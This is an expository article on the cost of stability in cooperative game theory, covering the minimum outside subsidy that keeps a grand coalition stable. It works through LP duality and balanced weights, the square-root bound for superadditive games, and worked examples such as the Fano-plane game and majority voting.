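# How large a subsidy must be to keep a grand coalition together: bounds on the cost of stability

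## Why a coalition that gains by staying together can still break up

The cost of stability is a measure from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people, firms or states form groups and share what the groups earn. Often the members would earn the most in total by all working together, but some of them could earn more for themselves by leaving to form a smaller group. An outsider who wants to keep the whole group together can offer a subsidy on condition that everybody stays. The cost of stability is the smallest subsidy that leaves no smaller group with a reason to leave.

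### Three partners with nothing stable to agree on

A coalitional game consists of n players and a value v(S) for every group S of them, which is the amount of money S can earn by itself and divide freely among its members. The grand coalition, N, is the group of all the players. Suppose three partners, A, B and C, earn 12 together, so v(N) = 12. Any two of them earn 10 without the third, and one partner alone earns 0.

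The partners have to divide the 12. If they take 4 each, A and B receive 8 between them, but they could earn 10 without C. Both would gain by leaving and taking 5 each. A group that would earn more alone than its members now receive in total is a breakaway group (game theorists usually say "blocking coalition"). In *The Cost of Stability in Network Flow Games*, Resnick, Bachrach and colleagues (2009) explain why one should expect such a group to leave: its members can earn v(S) on their own, pay one another what they were getting before, and still have money left to share.

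The core is the set of divisions of v(N) under which no group can earn more by breaking away. If a pair could earn only 7, the equal split of 12 would be in the core, because every pair would receive 8. When a pair can earn 10, no division of 12 is in the core. Each partner belongs to two of the three pairs, so the amounts the three pairs receive count every share twice and add up to 24. The average pair therefore gets 8, so at least one pair gets 8 or less and could earn more by leaving. For example, if A and B take 6 each and C gets nothing, C can offer A 7 of the 10 they could earn together and keep 3.

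A group that leaves can break up too. If A and B leave and take 5 each, C can tempt B back by offering 6. The core tests whether any group has a reason to leave, but it doesn't predict who will end up working together.

### Kinds of game

A game is superadditive when any two groups S and T with no member in common earn at least as much together as apart, so that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). For example, two workshops that merge could carry on exactly as before under one roof. Bousquet, Li and Vetta (2015), in *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs*, call superadditivity the standard assumption in this literature, since any large group can split into smaller ones that work separately. The three partners' game satisfies this condition because a pair and a single partner earn 10 in total apart and 12 together.

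In a superadditive game, no way of splitting up the players earns more in total than the grand coalition. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* that the grand coalition can still fall apart. When A and B leave C, total earnings drop from 12 to 10.

*Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games* (Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia, 2011) describes a similar-looking case in which three companies plan an advertising campaign. All three together would make $12 million, companies A and B without C would make $10 million, and any company alone would make $4 million. The core is again empty, but for the simpler reason that the companies would make $14 million in total if A and B worked as a pair and C worked alone. Anyone who wants them in one campaign must therefore add at least $2 million. That is also enough, since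 it allows payments of $5 million each to A and B and $4 million to C. The three partners, by contrast, cannot make more than 12 under any arrangement. Their core is empty because the three pairs overlap, and 12 is not enough to give every pair at once what it could make on its own.

A game is anonymous if a group's value depends only on its size. The partners' game is anonymous because any two of them earn 10.

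In a simple game, every group either wins (value 1) or loses (value 0), and adding members never turns a win into a loss. An example is a committee of three that awards a prize by majority vote. A veto player is one without whom no group wins, such as a permanent member of the UN Security Council in a vote on a substantive resolution. A simple game has a stable division, and so a non-empty core, exactly when it has at least one veto player. Suppose that nobody has a veto. Then, whichever player is left out, the others still win, so they will leave unless they receive the whole prize between them. The omitted player must therefore receive 0. The same holds for every player, so everyone would have to receive nothing, which is impossible because the shares must add up to 1. The majority committee has no veto player, so no division of its prize is stable. When there are veto players, the core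 consists of the divisions that give them the entire prize, in any proportions.

### What the outsider pays, and on what terms

To keep the three partners together, each pair must receive at least 10. Adding the amounts for the three pairs gives at least 30 and counts each partner twice, so the partners need at least 15 in total. Paying each partner 5 is enough. Together they earn 12, so the smallest sufficient subsidy is 3. The relative cost of stability, which is the smallest stable total divided by v(N), is 15/12 = 1.25.

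Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, prove that the smallest total payment that keeps everyone together in an anonymous game, where a group's earnings depend only on its size, gives every player the highest earnings per head that a group of any size can make. A pair of partners makes 5 a head and the trio makes only 4, so everyone must get 5. For games without this symmetry, finding the smallest payment is a linear programming problem.

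An outsider pays the subsidy only if everyone stays, and the players may divide it in any way. Formally, the outsider adds an amount Δ to v(N) and leaves the value of every other group unchanged. The subsidy needed is the smallest Δ for which the altered game has a non-empty core.

The example of the partners shows why each of these terms matters. If they had to raise the 3 among themselves, they would still have only 12 to divide. If the outsider gave each partner 1 unconditionally, a pair on an equal split would have 10 by staying (4 each, plus the gift) and 12 by leaving. They would still gain 2 by leaving, just as they would without the gift. Free division matters too, because a total of 15 keeps every pair from leaving only if each partner gets exactly 5. If a sponsor paid the full 3 but insisted on shares of 6, 5 and 4, the two worse-paid partners would leave, since they would have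 9 between them and could earn 10 on their own.

The sponsor also has to pay the subsidy, not just promise it. For games in which players choose their strategies separately, Monderer and Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that an outsider can sometimes influence the players by promising payments it never has to make. Bachrach and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that this cannot happen here. If the subsidy works, everybody stays and the sponsor must pay. The subsidy can also exceed what the players would lose by breaking up. When a pair leaves, the three partners together earn 2 less, but preventing that takes a subsidy of 3. The 3 is a transfer to the partners, so the money isn't wasted, but a sponsor with no interest of its own in keeping them together would have little reason to offer it.

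The outsider can always keep the players together by topping up the pot until each player receives as much as the best-earning group could make in total, since no group can then do better by leaving. For the partners, this crude method means 12 each, or 36 in all, against the 15 that they need. In any game where adding members never lowers a group's value, the best-earning group is N itself, so the relative cost of stability never exceeds n, the number of players. A game reaches this bound if every group, even a single player, earns 1, because each player must then receive 1 and the total is n. That game is far from superadditive, though, since its players together earn no more than any one of them could alone.

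### Where the idea came from

The idea of a bargain that no group can improve on for itself goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Robert Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, wrote that the core was "first explicitly defined by Gillies" (Donald Gillies, in work dating from 1953), although John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already used it. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues instead that Shapley first defined the core as a solution, in 1955. The usual practice is to credit both Gillies and Shapley, according to the American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007*.

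Many games have an empty core, so in 1966 Shapley and Martin Shubik relaxed the requirement to let a group count as stable unless it would gain more than some fixed amount by leaving. This is much the same as charging a penalty for exit. The other remedy, a subsidy, came mostly from work on cost sharing, where the members split a bill rather than a profit. Meir, Zick and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks*, cite papers by Jain and Vazirani from 2001 and by Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani from 2005 as examples. Most of this work dealt with one optimization problem at a time, such as laying out a network or siting facilities.

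Bachrach and his co-authors introduced the term "cost of stability" in two 2009 conference papers. That same year, Bejan and Gómez independently proposed a model in which a tax on the players funds the subsidy. In their 2018 journal paper, which merges four conference papers, Bachrach and colleagues set out to bound the subsidy for whole classes of games defined by simple conditions such as superadditivity or anonymity. Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games*, study farmers who share a vehicle to deliver their produce and have to split the cost of the round trip. They list the cost of stability beside Shapley and Shubik's relaxed core as a standard way to handle an empty core, and suggest that a local government could use bounds on this cost to budget for a subsidy.

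### One name for three quantities

These papers use "cost of stability" to mean different things. In the 2009 paper, Bachrach and colleagues use it for the subsidy alone, which is 3 for the three partners. Resnick and colleagues use it for the total payment of 15, which is the players' own earnings plus the subsidy. The 2018 paper calls the subsidy the "additive" cost of stability and the total payment divided by v(N) the "multiplicative" cost of stability. Meir and colleagues had called that ratio the relative cost of stability in 2011.

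The ratio has the advantage of not depending on the unit of money. If every group's value doubles, the subsidy doubles and the ratio stays the same. But adding the same amount to every group's value can change the ratio. In a small example from the 2018 paper, two players who each earn 0 alone and 1 together need no subsidy. If 2 is added to every value, each player earns 2 alone and the pair earns 3, so they need a total of 4 to stay together, which requires a subsidy of 1.

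The term "relative cost of stability" has two definitions. One divides by the value of the grand coalition, while Meir and colleagues, in the 2013 paper, divide by the value of the best partition, which is the most the players can earn in total if they may split into separate groups. The two ratios are equal in a superadditive game, where the grand coalition is itself the best partition, but they can differ greatly in other games.

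A weighted voting game is a simple game in which a group wins when its votes reach a quota. In one such game, ten voters have one vote each, the quota is four, and a winning group gets a prize worth 1. If the voters sit in a circle, there are ten groups of four neighbours. Each group can win by itself, so its members must together receive at least 1 to stay in the grand coalition. Each voter belongs to four of these groups, so adding up the ten groups' payments counts every voter four times. Four times the total payment is therefore at least 10, and the total is at least 2.5. Paying each voter 0.25 achieves this minimum. The grand coalition wins only one prize, so dividing the minimum payment by v(N) gives 2.5. But eight of the ten voters could form two groups of four and win a prize each, so the best partition is worth 2, and dividing by that value gives 1.25.

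| Term and source | What it measures | Three partners | Ten voters, quota four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cost of stability", Bachrach and colleagues (2009) | Subsidy to the grand coalition | 3 | 1.5 |
| "Cost of stability", Resnick and colleagues | Total payment | 15 | 2.5 |
| "Multiplicative cost of stability", Bachrach and colleagues (2018); "relative cost of stability", Meir and colleagues (2011) | Total payment divided by v(N) | 1.25 | 2.5 |
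| "Relative cost of stability", Meir and colleagues (2013) | Total payment divided by the value of the best partition | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The gap between 2.5 and 1.25 reflects work that a single team leaves undone. The 2009 paper suggests reading votes as resources and the quota as the amount that one task takes. The example then has ten workers and jobs that need four workers each. All ten working as one team finish one job, while two separate teams could finish two. So 1 of the 1.5 subsidy makes up for the lost job, and only 0.5 goes on overlapping claims like those that divide the three partners. A sponsor content with two teams would pay just the 0.5. From here on, "subsidy" means the outside payment alone, and the relative cost of stability uses v(N) as its divisor unless the text names the best partition.

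## Calculating the smallest stabilizing payment

Adding up what each pair of partners could earn, then halving the result because each partner is in two pairs, gave the smallest stable total of 15. The same method worked for the ten voters, with ten groups in place of three pairs. Both games are so symmetric that it is obvious which groups to add up. In other games, linear programming, which minimizes or maximizes a sum subject to limits on other sums, finds the right groups.

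### Two programs with one answer

Let p(S) stand for the total that the members of group S receive. A sponsor who wants to spend as little as possible has to solve this problem:

minimise p(N), subject to p(S) ≥ v(S) for every group S, with no payment below 0.

The grand coalition is one of the groups, so the total can never fall below v(N). Bachrach and colleagues (2009) use this program to show that a smallest sufficient subsidy always exists, because a group stays when it could earn exactly its current payment by leaving. If groups left in such cases, every subsidy above 3 would hold the three partners together but 3 itself would not, so there would be no smallest sufficient subsidy.

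Call the payments to the three partners a, b and c. The sponsor must minimise a + b + c while keeping a + b, a + c and b + c at 10 or more and the total at 12 or more. The solution is still 5 each. The earlier proof that the partners need at least 15 amounts to multiplying each pair's constraint by ½ and adding the results:

½(a + b) + ½(a + c) + ½(b + c) ≥ 5 + 5 + 5.

The left side is a + b + c. Other multipliers give weaker bounds. For example, putting 1 on the constraint for A and B and 0 on the rest shows only that the total is at least 10.

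The general argument has the same form. Give every group S a weight λ(S) of 0 or more, chosen so that the weights of the groups containing any one player add up to at most 1. Then, with Σ meaning the sum over all groups,

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S)p(S) ≤ p(N).

The first inequality holds because every group receives at least its value. The second holds because the middle sum includes each player's payment once for each group the player belongs to, multiplied by that group's weight, and these weights add up to at most 1.

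Every permitted choice of weights therefore sets a floor under the total payment. Finding the highest floor is a linear program too, which mathematicians call the dual of the original one:

maximise Σ λ(S)v(S), subject to each player's weights adding up to at most 1, with no weight below 0.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the highest floor equals the smallest sufficient payment.

The dual allows a player's weights to add up to less than 1, but nothing is gained by it. Raising the weight on the group that consists of that player alone makes up the shortfall, and it cannot lower the sum, because no group has a negative value. It is therefore enough to consider balanced weights, which add up to exactly 1 for every player. Dividing by v(N) gives the formula on which the later bounds rest:

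relative cost of stability = the maximum of Σ λ(S)v(S) over all balanced weights, divided by v(N).

Giving the grand coalition a weight of 1 and every other group a weight of 0 produces a ratio of 1, so the maximum is at least 1.

### A game with unequal players

Suppose a founder has two votes, three investors have one vote each, and any group with at least three votes wins a prize worth 1. The founder can win with any one investor, and the three investors can win without the founder. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) gives a set of balanced weights for four players that fits this case. It puts ⅓ on each of the founder's three pairs and ⅔ on the group of three investors. The weights on the groups containing the founder sum to ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1, and those on the groups containing each investor sum to ⅓ + ⅔ = 1. All four groups win, so the weighted sum of their prizes is 5/3, and no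 stable total payment can be smaller.

The weights also determine how to divide the money. For the total to equal the floor, every group with a positive weight must receive exactly its value, because any excess would raise the total above the floor. Each of the founder's pairs must therefore receive exactly 1, so the investors all get the same amount. The three investors together must also receive 1, so each gets ⅓ and the founder gets ⅔. These payments add up to 5/3 and leave no winning group with less than 1. The sponsor has to add ⅔ of the prize, and no other division of the 5/3 would be stable. By the same reasoning, each of the three partners must get exactly 5.

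### Balanced weights as divided time

Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, interprets balanced weights as a way for players to divide one unit of time each among groups. Every member of a group S must give it the same fraction of their time, λ(S), and the group then earns λ(S)v(S). The three partners do best if each spends half the year on a venture with one partner and half on a venture with the other. Each of the three ventures then earns 5, half of what it would earn in a full year. The total is 15, compared with 12 if the partners work full-time as a trio.

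The partners cannot schedule this if both members of a pair must work at the same hours. While A and B work together, C has nobody to work with. At every moment the partners would be split into separate groups, and no such split earns more than 12 a year. To reach 15, A must be able to do its share of the work with B while B is busy with C. It is easier to imagine the partners dividing money instead of time, with each putting half its capital into each of two ventures.

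Shapley and Shubik had used the same idea in their 1968 paper, and they credited its essence to a 1962 correspondence with David Cantor and Michael Maschler. They imagined a market in which each trader starts with one unit of a personal commodity, such as time or labour, and can divide it among groups. From any game they built a second one, its "cover", in which every group is worth the most that its members could earn by dividing their units in this way. In the cover of the partners' game, the grand coalition is worth 15. The smallest stable total is thus the grand coalition's value in the cover, which Shapley and Shubik had defined four decades before anyone called the extra money the cost of stability. The partners would earn 15 without a subsidy if they could divide their time or labour like the traders. Because they can't, the sponsor has to pay the difference between 15 and what they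 earn together.

### Part-time and full-time membership

If every weight must be 0 or 1, each player belongs full-time to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition of the players and the weighted sum is their total earnings. In a superadditive game, the best partition earns v(N). The relative cost of stability is therefore the ratio of the most the players could earn with part-time memberships to the most they can earn with full-time ones.

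In optimization, the integrality gap is the ratio between the values of the best fractional solution and the best whole-number solution. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the relative cost of stability equals the integrality gap of the dual program. This link is useful because computer scientists have studied such gaps for many other problems, including set cover. In a game that is not superadditive, the gap is still the ratio of the smallest stable total to the value of the best partition, which may be more than v(N). This ratio matches the 2013 definition of the relative cost of stability by Meir and colleagues.

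In the advertising campaign, the subsidy only had to cover the difference between what the best partition earned and v(N). Bachrach and colleagues showed in 2009 that this difference can be too small, so the calculation can't always avoid fractional weights. In a game with nine voters who have one vote each, a quota of six and a prize worth 1, no partition contains two winning groups, so the difference is 0. But if the voters are divided into three blocs of three, any two blocs can win, and weights of ½ on the three pairs of blocs give a total of 1.5. The sponsor must therefore add half the prize, even though the voters would gain nothing in total by splitting up.

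### When no subsidy is needed

If the relative cost of stability is 1, the smallest stable total is v(N), which the players earn without a subsidy, so the core is not empty. If some balanced weights give a sum above v(N), every stable total is above v(N) and the core is empty. This is the Bondareva–Shapley theorem: a game has a non-empty core exactly when no balanced weights give a sum above v(N). Olga Bondareva published it in 1963, and Shapley proved it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

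Under the theorem, one suitable set of weights is enough to prove that a core is empty. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, also titled *Cooperative Games*, use the example of an expedition that has found treasure. It takes two people to carry one piece home. If the number of members, n, is odd, one of them has no partner, and the expedition brings home (n − 1)/2 pieces. Each member belongs to n − 1 pairs, so weights of 1/(n − 1) on every pair are balanced. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the weighted sum is n/2 pieces. This is half a piece more than the expedition can carry, so the core is empty.

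Here the weights also give the exact subsidy. Paying each member the value of half a piece costs n/2 in total, and no group can carry home more than that per member. For odd n, the sponsor must therefore add half a piece, however large the expedition is. The relative cost of stability is then n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three members and 1.01 for 101. If n is even, everyone has a partner, an equal split is stable, and the sponsor pays nothing.

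### The largest possible ratio, and changes of scale

The previous section gave a bound of n on the relative cost of stability in monotone games, where adding members never lowers a group's value. The formula implies the same bound and shows when a game reaches it.

In a monotone game no group is worth more than v(N), so the weighted sum is at most v(N) times the total weight. The weights of the groups containing any given player sum to 1, so adding these sums over all n players gives n. This count includes each group's weight once for each of its members, and so at least once. The total weight is therefore at most n, and so is the ratio.

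The ratio equals n only if all the weight is on groups of one and each player alone can earn as much as the grand coalition. If groups with fewer than k members earn nothing, adding up the weights player by player counts each useful group's weight at least k times, so the bound drops to n/k. The ten voters needed groups of four, so their bound is 10/4, which equals their ratio of 2.5. The next section proves that superadditivity lowers the general bound from n to the square root of n.

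In the formula, doubling every group's value doubles both the weighted sum and v(N), so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant c to every value can change the ratio, because it raises v(N) by c but raises the weighted sum by c times the total weight. The total weight is more than 1 whenever any group smaller than the grand coalition has weight, so the constant then raises the weighted sum by more than it raises v(N).

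Bachrach and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the effect of adding a constant c to every coalition's value can be hard to predict, but a large enough constant will make any game with two or more players unstable. If each of the n single-player coalitions has a weight of 1, the weighted sum of their values rises by nc, while v(N) rises by only c. In the earlier example of two players who earn 0 alone and 1 together, adding 1 to every value gives each player 1 alone and the pair 2, which is just enough to keep them together. Any larger constant creates a need for a subsidy. Similarly, a government that gave every consortium the same start-up grant, whatever its size, would encourage large consortia to split.

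### Too many groups to list

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 groups, and the sponsor's program has one constraint for each. Twenty players form more than a million groups, and thirty more than a billion. Even listing the value of every group would take that many numbers.

Small games can also be solved through the dual. There are infinitely many sets of balanced weights, but only the corners of the feasible region need checking, because a linear program always has a best solution at a corner. The corners correspond to minimal balanced collections, which are sets of groups that have balanced weights but would not if any group were removed. For three players there are six: the grand coalition, the three single players, each of the three pairs together with the player it omits, and the three pairs. All except the last are partitions, and in a superadditive game no partition earns more than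 v(N). The smallest stable total in such a game is therefore the greater of v(N) and half the sum of the three pairs' values. Since no pair earns more than v(N), this total is at most 1.5 times v(N), a ratio that the expedition of three reaches.

Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, wrote a program that lists all these collections for up to seven players.

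| Players | Groups | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 63 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 127 | 132,422,036 |

The list for seven players took 63 hours to compute, but it depends only on the number of players, so one list serves for every game of that size. Using the six-player list, Laplace Mermoud and colleagues took 0.96 seconds to confirm that 5,000 random games had non-empty cores, while a standard linear programming method took 24.85 seconds. The table suggests that this approach will not be practical much beyond seven players.

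Larger games require a way to solve the sponsor's program without writing out all its constraints. Under a proposed set of payments p, the deficit of a group S is v(S) − p(S), the amount by which the group could do better alone. If the largest deficit is 0 or less, the payments are stable. Otherwise, the proposal breaks the constraint for the group with the largest deficit. For example, if a sponsor offers the three partners 6, 6 and 3, A and C together get 9 but could earn 10, so the proposal breaks the constraint a + c ≥ 10. A separation oracle is a procedure that either confirms that a proposal meets every constraint or finds one that it breaks.

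The ellipsoid method can solve a linear program using only such a procedure. It surrounds the possible solutions with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and tests the point at the centre. If that point breaks a constraint, everything on the wrong side of the centre breaks it too. The method discards that half, draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains and tests again. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the problem, roughly like a fixed power of the number of players rather than like 2ⁿ. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that if one can find the largest deficit in polynomial time, one can also decide in polynomial time whether a given subsidy is enough.

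In an anonymous game, the group with the largest deficit is easy to find, because among groups of the same size it is always the lowest-paid players. We can rank the players by pay and check the lowest-paid one, the lowest-paid two and so on. With thirty players, this takes thirty checks instead of about a billion. Not every game with a short description has such a shortcut. A list of votes and a quota completely describes a weighted voting game, but the problem can be intractable when the numbers of votes are very large.

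For the farmers who share a delivery vehicle, even one group's value is hard to calculate because it requires finding the shortest round trip to all the group's farms. Besson Niebles and colleagues therefore study a version that checks only single farmers and groups containing all the farmers but one. With twenty farmers, this means checking 40 groups besides the whole association. These groups match complaints that a logistics expert had heard from members. Some thought they would pay less by delivering alone, and some thought that certain other farmers cost the association too much.

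Ignoring the other groups can only lower the calculated subsidy, sometimes by a lot. In the game with ten voters and a quota of four, a sponsor who checked only single voters and groups of nine would conclude that paying each voter 1/9 of the prize was enough. That requires a subsidy of 1/9 of the prize, but keeping groups of four from leaving requires a subsidy of 1.5 times the prize.

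## Superadditive games: the square-root bound

The relative cost of stability can be as high as n in a monotone game with n players, but not in a superadditive one, because n players who each earn 1 alone must then earn at least n together. In 2009 Bachrach and colleagues proved that the relative cost of stability in a superadditive game is at most √n. With a hundred players, the smallest stable total is therefore at most ten times what the grand coalition earns.

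The proof starts from the formula for the ratio in terms of balanced weights. It first narrows down which groups need any weight, then bounds the total weight they can have.

### Why only overlapping groups need weight

In a game with four players, A, B, C and D, putting a weight of ½ on each of the pairs AB, CD, AC and BD gives balanced weights, since every player is in two of the pairs. AB and CD have no member in common, so by superadditivity they earn no more apart than the four players earn together. Replacing the ½ on each of these two pairs with a single ½ on the grand coalition therefore cannot lower the weighted sum. The weights stay balanced, because each player loses ½ on a pair and gains ½ on the grand coalition. Doing the same for AC and BD leaves a weight of 1 on the grand coalition and none on the pairs. The original weighted sum was therefore at most the grand coalition's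 value, so those weights do not show that a subsidy is needed.

In general, suppose that S and T both have weight and share no member. Let ε be the smaller of their two weights. Subtract ε from each and add ε to the weight of their union. The weighted sum changes by

ε × [v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T)],

which is never negative in a superadditive game.

These moves cannot cycle, because each one shifts weight to a larger group. To make this precise, multiply each group's weight by the square of its size and add up the results. Every move raises this total, since (s + t)² is greater than s² + t². Among all the balanced weights that give the highest weighted sum of values, choose those for which this total is greatest. If two groups with positive weight had no member in common, another move would raise the total again, which is impossible. So in some best set of weights, any two groups with positive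 weight share at least one member.

Shapley proved this lemma in 1967, in the same paper as his version of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Bachrach and colleagues gave their own proof in 2009 and credited Shapley in their 2018 paper.

For three players, the maximum ratio of 3/2 found in the previous section is less than √3 ≈ 1.73. The committee of three that awards a prize by majority vote has a ratio of exactly 3/2.

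### How much weight overlapping groups can carry

A superadditive game with no negative values is monotone, so the ratio is again at most the total weight. Let T be the smallest group with nonzero weight, and let m be its size. Two limits apply to the total weight.

The first limit on the total weight is m. For each of the m members of T, the weights of the groups containing that member add up to 1, so the sum over all members of T is m. This sum counts each group's weight at least once, because every group with positive weight shares a member with T.

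The second limit is n/m, by the same count as in the previous section, because every group with weight has at least m members.

If m is at most √n, the first limit keeps the total weight to √n or less. If m is greater than √n, then n/m is less than √n, and the second limit does the same. This proves the bound and also limits the subsidy to √n times the smallest exit penalty that would keep everyone together.

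The two limits are often much tighter than √n. With 100 players, the ratio is at most 4 if the smallest group with weight has either 4 or 25 members. The limits allow a ratio of 10 only if that group has exactly 10 members.

In a simple game, each limit corresponds to a way of paying the players. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the smallest winning group has m members. The sponsor could ensure that each member of that group gets 1, which costs m in total. Any other winning group overlaps with this one, so it includes a player who already gets 1. Alternatively, the sponsor could ensure that every player gets 1/m, which gives every winning group at least 1 and costs n/m in total. The cheaper method never costs more than √n.

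### Seven firms and seven trios

To come close to √n, a game needs winning groups of about √n members, any two of which overlap, with no player in too many of them. The lines of a finite projective plane form such groups. A plane of order q has q² + q + 1 points and the same number of lines, each of which is a set of q + 1 points. Each point is on q + 1 lines, and any two lines meet in exactly one point.

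The plane of order 2, known as the Fano plane, has seven points. Suppose that seven firms, A to G, are interested in a contract worth 1, and that a group can win it only if it includes one of these seven trios:

ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF.

Any two trios have exactly one firm in common, so two groups with no firm in common can never both win. This makes the game superadditive. For nobody to leave, every trio must receive at least 1, so the seven trios' payments must add up to at least 7. Each firm is in three trios, so that sum counts each firm's payment three times, and the total payment must be at least 7/3. Paying each firm 1/3 gives every trio exactly 1 and costs 7/3. The relative cost of stability is therefore 7/3, or about 2.33, compared with a bound of √7 ≈ 2.65. The contract provides 1, so the sponsor has to add the other 4/3.

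No other division of the 7/3 works. For the total to be this low, every trio must receive exactly 1. The three trios that include A receive 3 between them, and this sum counts A three times and every other firm once. It therefore equals the total payment plus two more payments to A:

3 = 7/3 + 2a, so a = 1/3.

The same argument applies to each of the other firms.

The plane of order 3 has 13 points and 13 lines of four points each. Each player must get ¼, so the total is 13/4 = 3.25, compared with the bound of √13 ≈ 3.61. For order q, the ratio is q + 1/(q + 1), which falls short of √n by less than ½. Planes exist for every prime-power order, so games of this kind can have arbitrarily many players. The plane of order 9 has 91 points and gives a ratio of 9.1. Adding nine players who contribute nothing to any group doesn't change the amount needed, so the highest possible ratio for a hundred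 players is between 9.1 and 10.

### The exact maximum

The lemma turns the search for the worst superadditive game into a problem about overlapping sets. Any collection of groups in which every two overlap defines a superadditive simple game, where a group wins if it contains a group from the collection. The ratio for that game is the most weight the collection can carry, so the highest ratio for n players is the most weight any such collection can carry.

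Mathematicians had studied this quantity under another name. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues point out that balanced weights are a "perfect fractional matching" of a hypergraph, which is a set of points together with some chosen subsets. Füredi (1990), in *Covering Pairs by q² + q + 1 Sets*, shows that the maximum for n players also answers a question about coverings. If every pair of elements in a set lies in at least one of n equal-sized subsets, how many times bigger than one subset can the whole set be? In the corresponding game, each subset is a player, and each element is a group made up of the subsets that contain it. If a subset contains two elements, the two corresponding groups share that player. W. H. Mills had worked out the answers for up to 13 subsets.

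| Players | Highest ratio in a superadditive game | √n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/2 = 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 9/5 = 1.80 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 12/5 = 2.40 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 5/2 = 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | 3.16 |
| 11 | 14/5 = 2.80 | 3.32 |
| 12 | 3 | 3.46 |
| 13 | 13/4 = 3.25 | 3.61 |

The founder and three investors in the previous section needed 5/3 of their prize, which is therefore the highest ratio for any four players in a superadditive game. The games on the planes with seven and 13 points also have the highest ratios for their numbers of players. If no plane of order q exists, the maximum for q² + q + 1 players is slightly lower. For example, there is no plane of order 6, so the highest ratio for 43 players is at most 6.12, rather than the 6.14 a plane would have given.

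An earlier result gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of players. A winning group is minimal if it would lose without any one of its members. Suppose that no minimal winning group in a superadditive simple game has more than r members. László Lovász proved that the ratio is at most r − 1 + 2/(r + 1) and conjectured that this could be lowered to r − 1 + 1/r. Füredi (1981), in *Maximum degree and fractional matchings in uniform hypergraphs*, proved the conjecture and showed that the ratio is at most r − 1 unless the minimal winning groups are the lines of a projective plane. He counts three players and their three pairs as the smallest plane, which gives the ratio of 3/2 for r = 2. If the largest minimal winning groups have three members, the ratio is at most 7/3 for any number of players. A sponsor who knows r can therefore get a much better estimate from it than from √n.

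### When only a group's size counts

In an anonymous game, let v_k be the value of any group of k players. The relative cost of stability then has an exact formula:

relative cost of stability = (n / v(N)) × the maximum of v_k / k over all k.

A group of size k earns v_k/k per head, and the formula follows from the earlier rule that every player receives the highest such amount in the smallest stable total. To see why a smaller total fails, let k* be the size that earns the most per head. The k* lowest-paid players receive at most k*/n of the total, so if the total is less than n × v_k*/k*, they receive less than v_k* and gain by leaving.

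The formula doesn't require superadditivity, and it also gives the ratio of 2.5 for the ten voters. If an anonymous game is also superadditive, the ratio stays below 2 however many players there are. In 2009 Bachrach and colleagues showed that doubling everyone's equal share of v(N) is always enough to keep the players together. Their 2018 paper improves the bound to

2 − 2/(n + 1), which is the same as 2n/(n + 1).

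The proof treats groups with more than half the players separately from the rest. A group with more than half has at least (n + 1)/2 members and earns at most v(N), so by the formula it gives a ratio of at most n divided by (n + 1)/2, which is the bound. Now take a group of k players, where k is at most half of n. If at most j separate groups of that size fit in the grand coalition, then j is at least 2, and superadditivity makes v(N) at least j times v_k. Groups of size k therefore give a ratio of at most (n/k)/j. Since n/k is less than j + 1, this is less than (j + 1)/j, and so less than 3/2. With three or more players, the bound is at least 3/2, so these groups stay below it. With two players, the ratio is 1.

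Majority rule among five players reaches the bound. Any three of them can win a prize worth 1, so the highest earnings per head are 1/3 and the smallest stable total is 5 × 1/3 = 5/3. The sponsor therefore adds 2/3 of the prize. Counting groups gives the same total. Each of the ten groups of three must receive at least 1, and each player belongs to six of them, so six times the total must be at least 10. For an even number of players, the true maximum is a little below the bound, because a majority then needs n/2 + 1 members. With six players, majority rule needs a total of 6/4 = 1.5, while the bound is 12/7 ≈ 1.71.

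Stability can cost more when players have unequal votes. Give the five players 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes and set the quota at 5, which is again a bare majority. Paying 1/5 of the prize per vote gives every winning group at least 1 and costs 9/5 in total, the maximum for five players in the table. No smaller total is stable, because the following weights are balanced and add up to 9/5: 1/5 on each pair with 3 and 2 votes, 3/5 on the group with 3, 1 and 1, and 2/5 on each group with 2, 2 and 1.

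The gap in the ratio between anonymous and non-anonymous superadditive games widens as the number of players grows. With 91 players, an anonymous superadditive game has a ratio of at most 1.98, while the game on the plane of order 9 has a ratio of 9.1.

### Small groups with no member in common

Majority rule among seven players and the game of the seven firms are more alike than their ratios suggest. Under majority rule, any four players win, so the ratio is 7/4 = 1.75. In both games, 64 of the 127 possible groups win. The firms' game differs from majority rule in only 14 groups: the seven trios win, and the seven groups of four that remain when a trio leaves lose. This is enough to raise the ratio from 1.75 to 2.33. A trio that must receive the whole prize needs an average of 1/3 per member, while a group of four needs only 1/4. (The firms' game has no equivalent with votes and a quota,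 since a superadditive weighted voting game always has a ratio below 2.)

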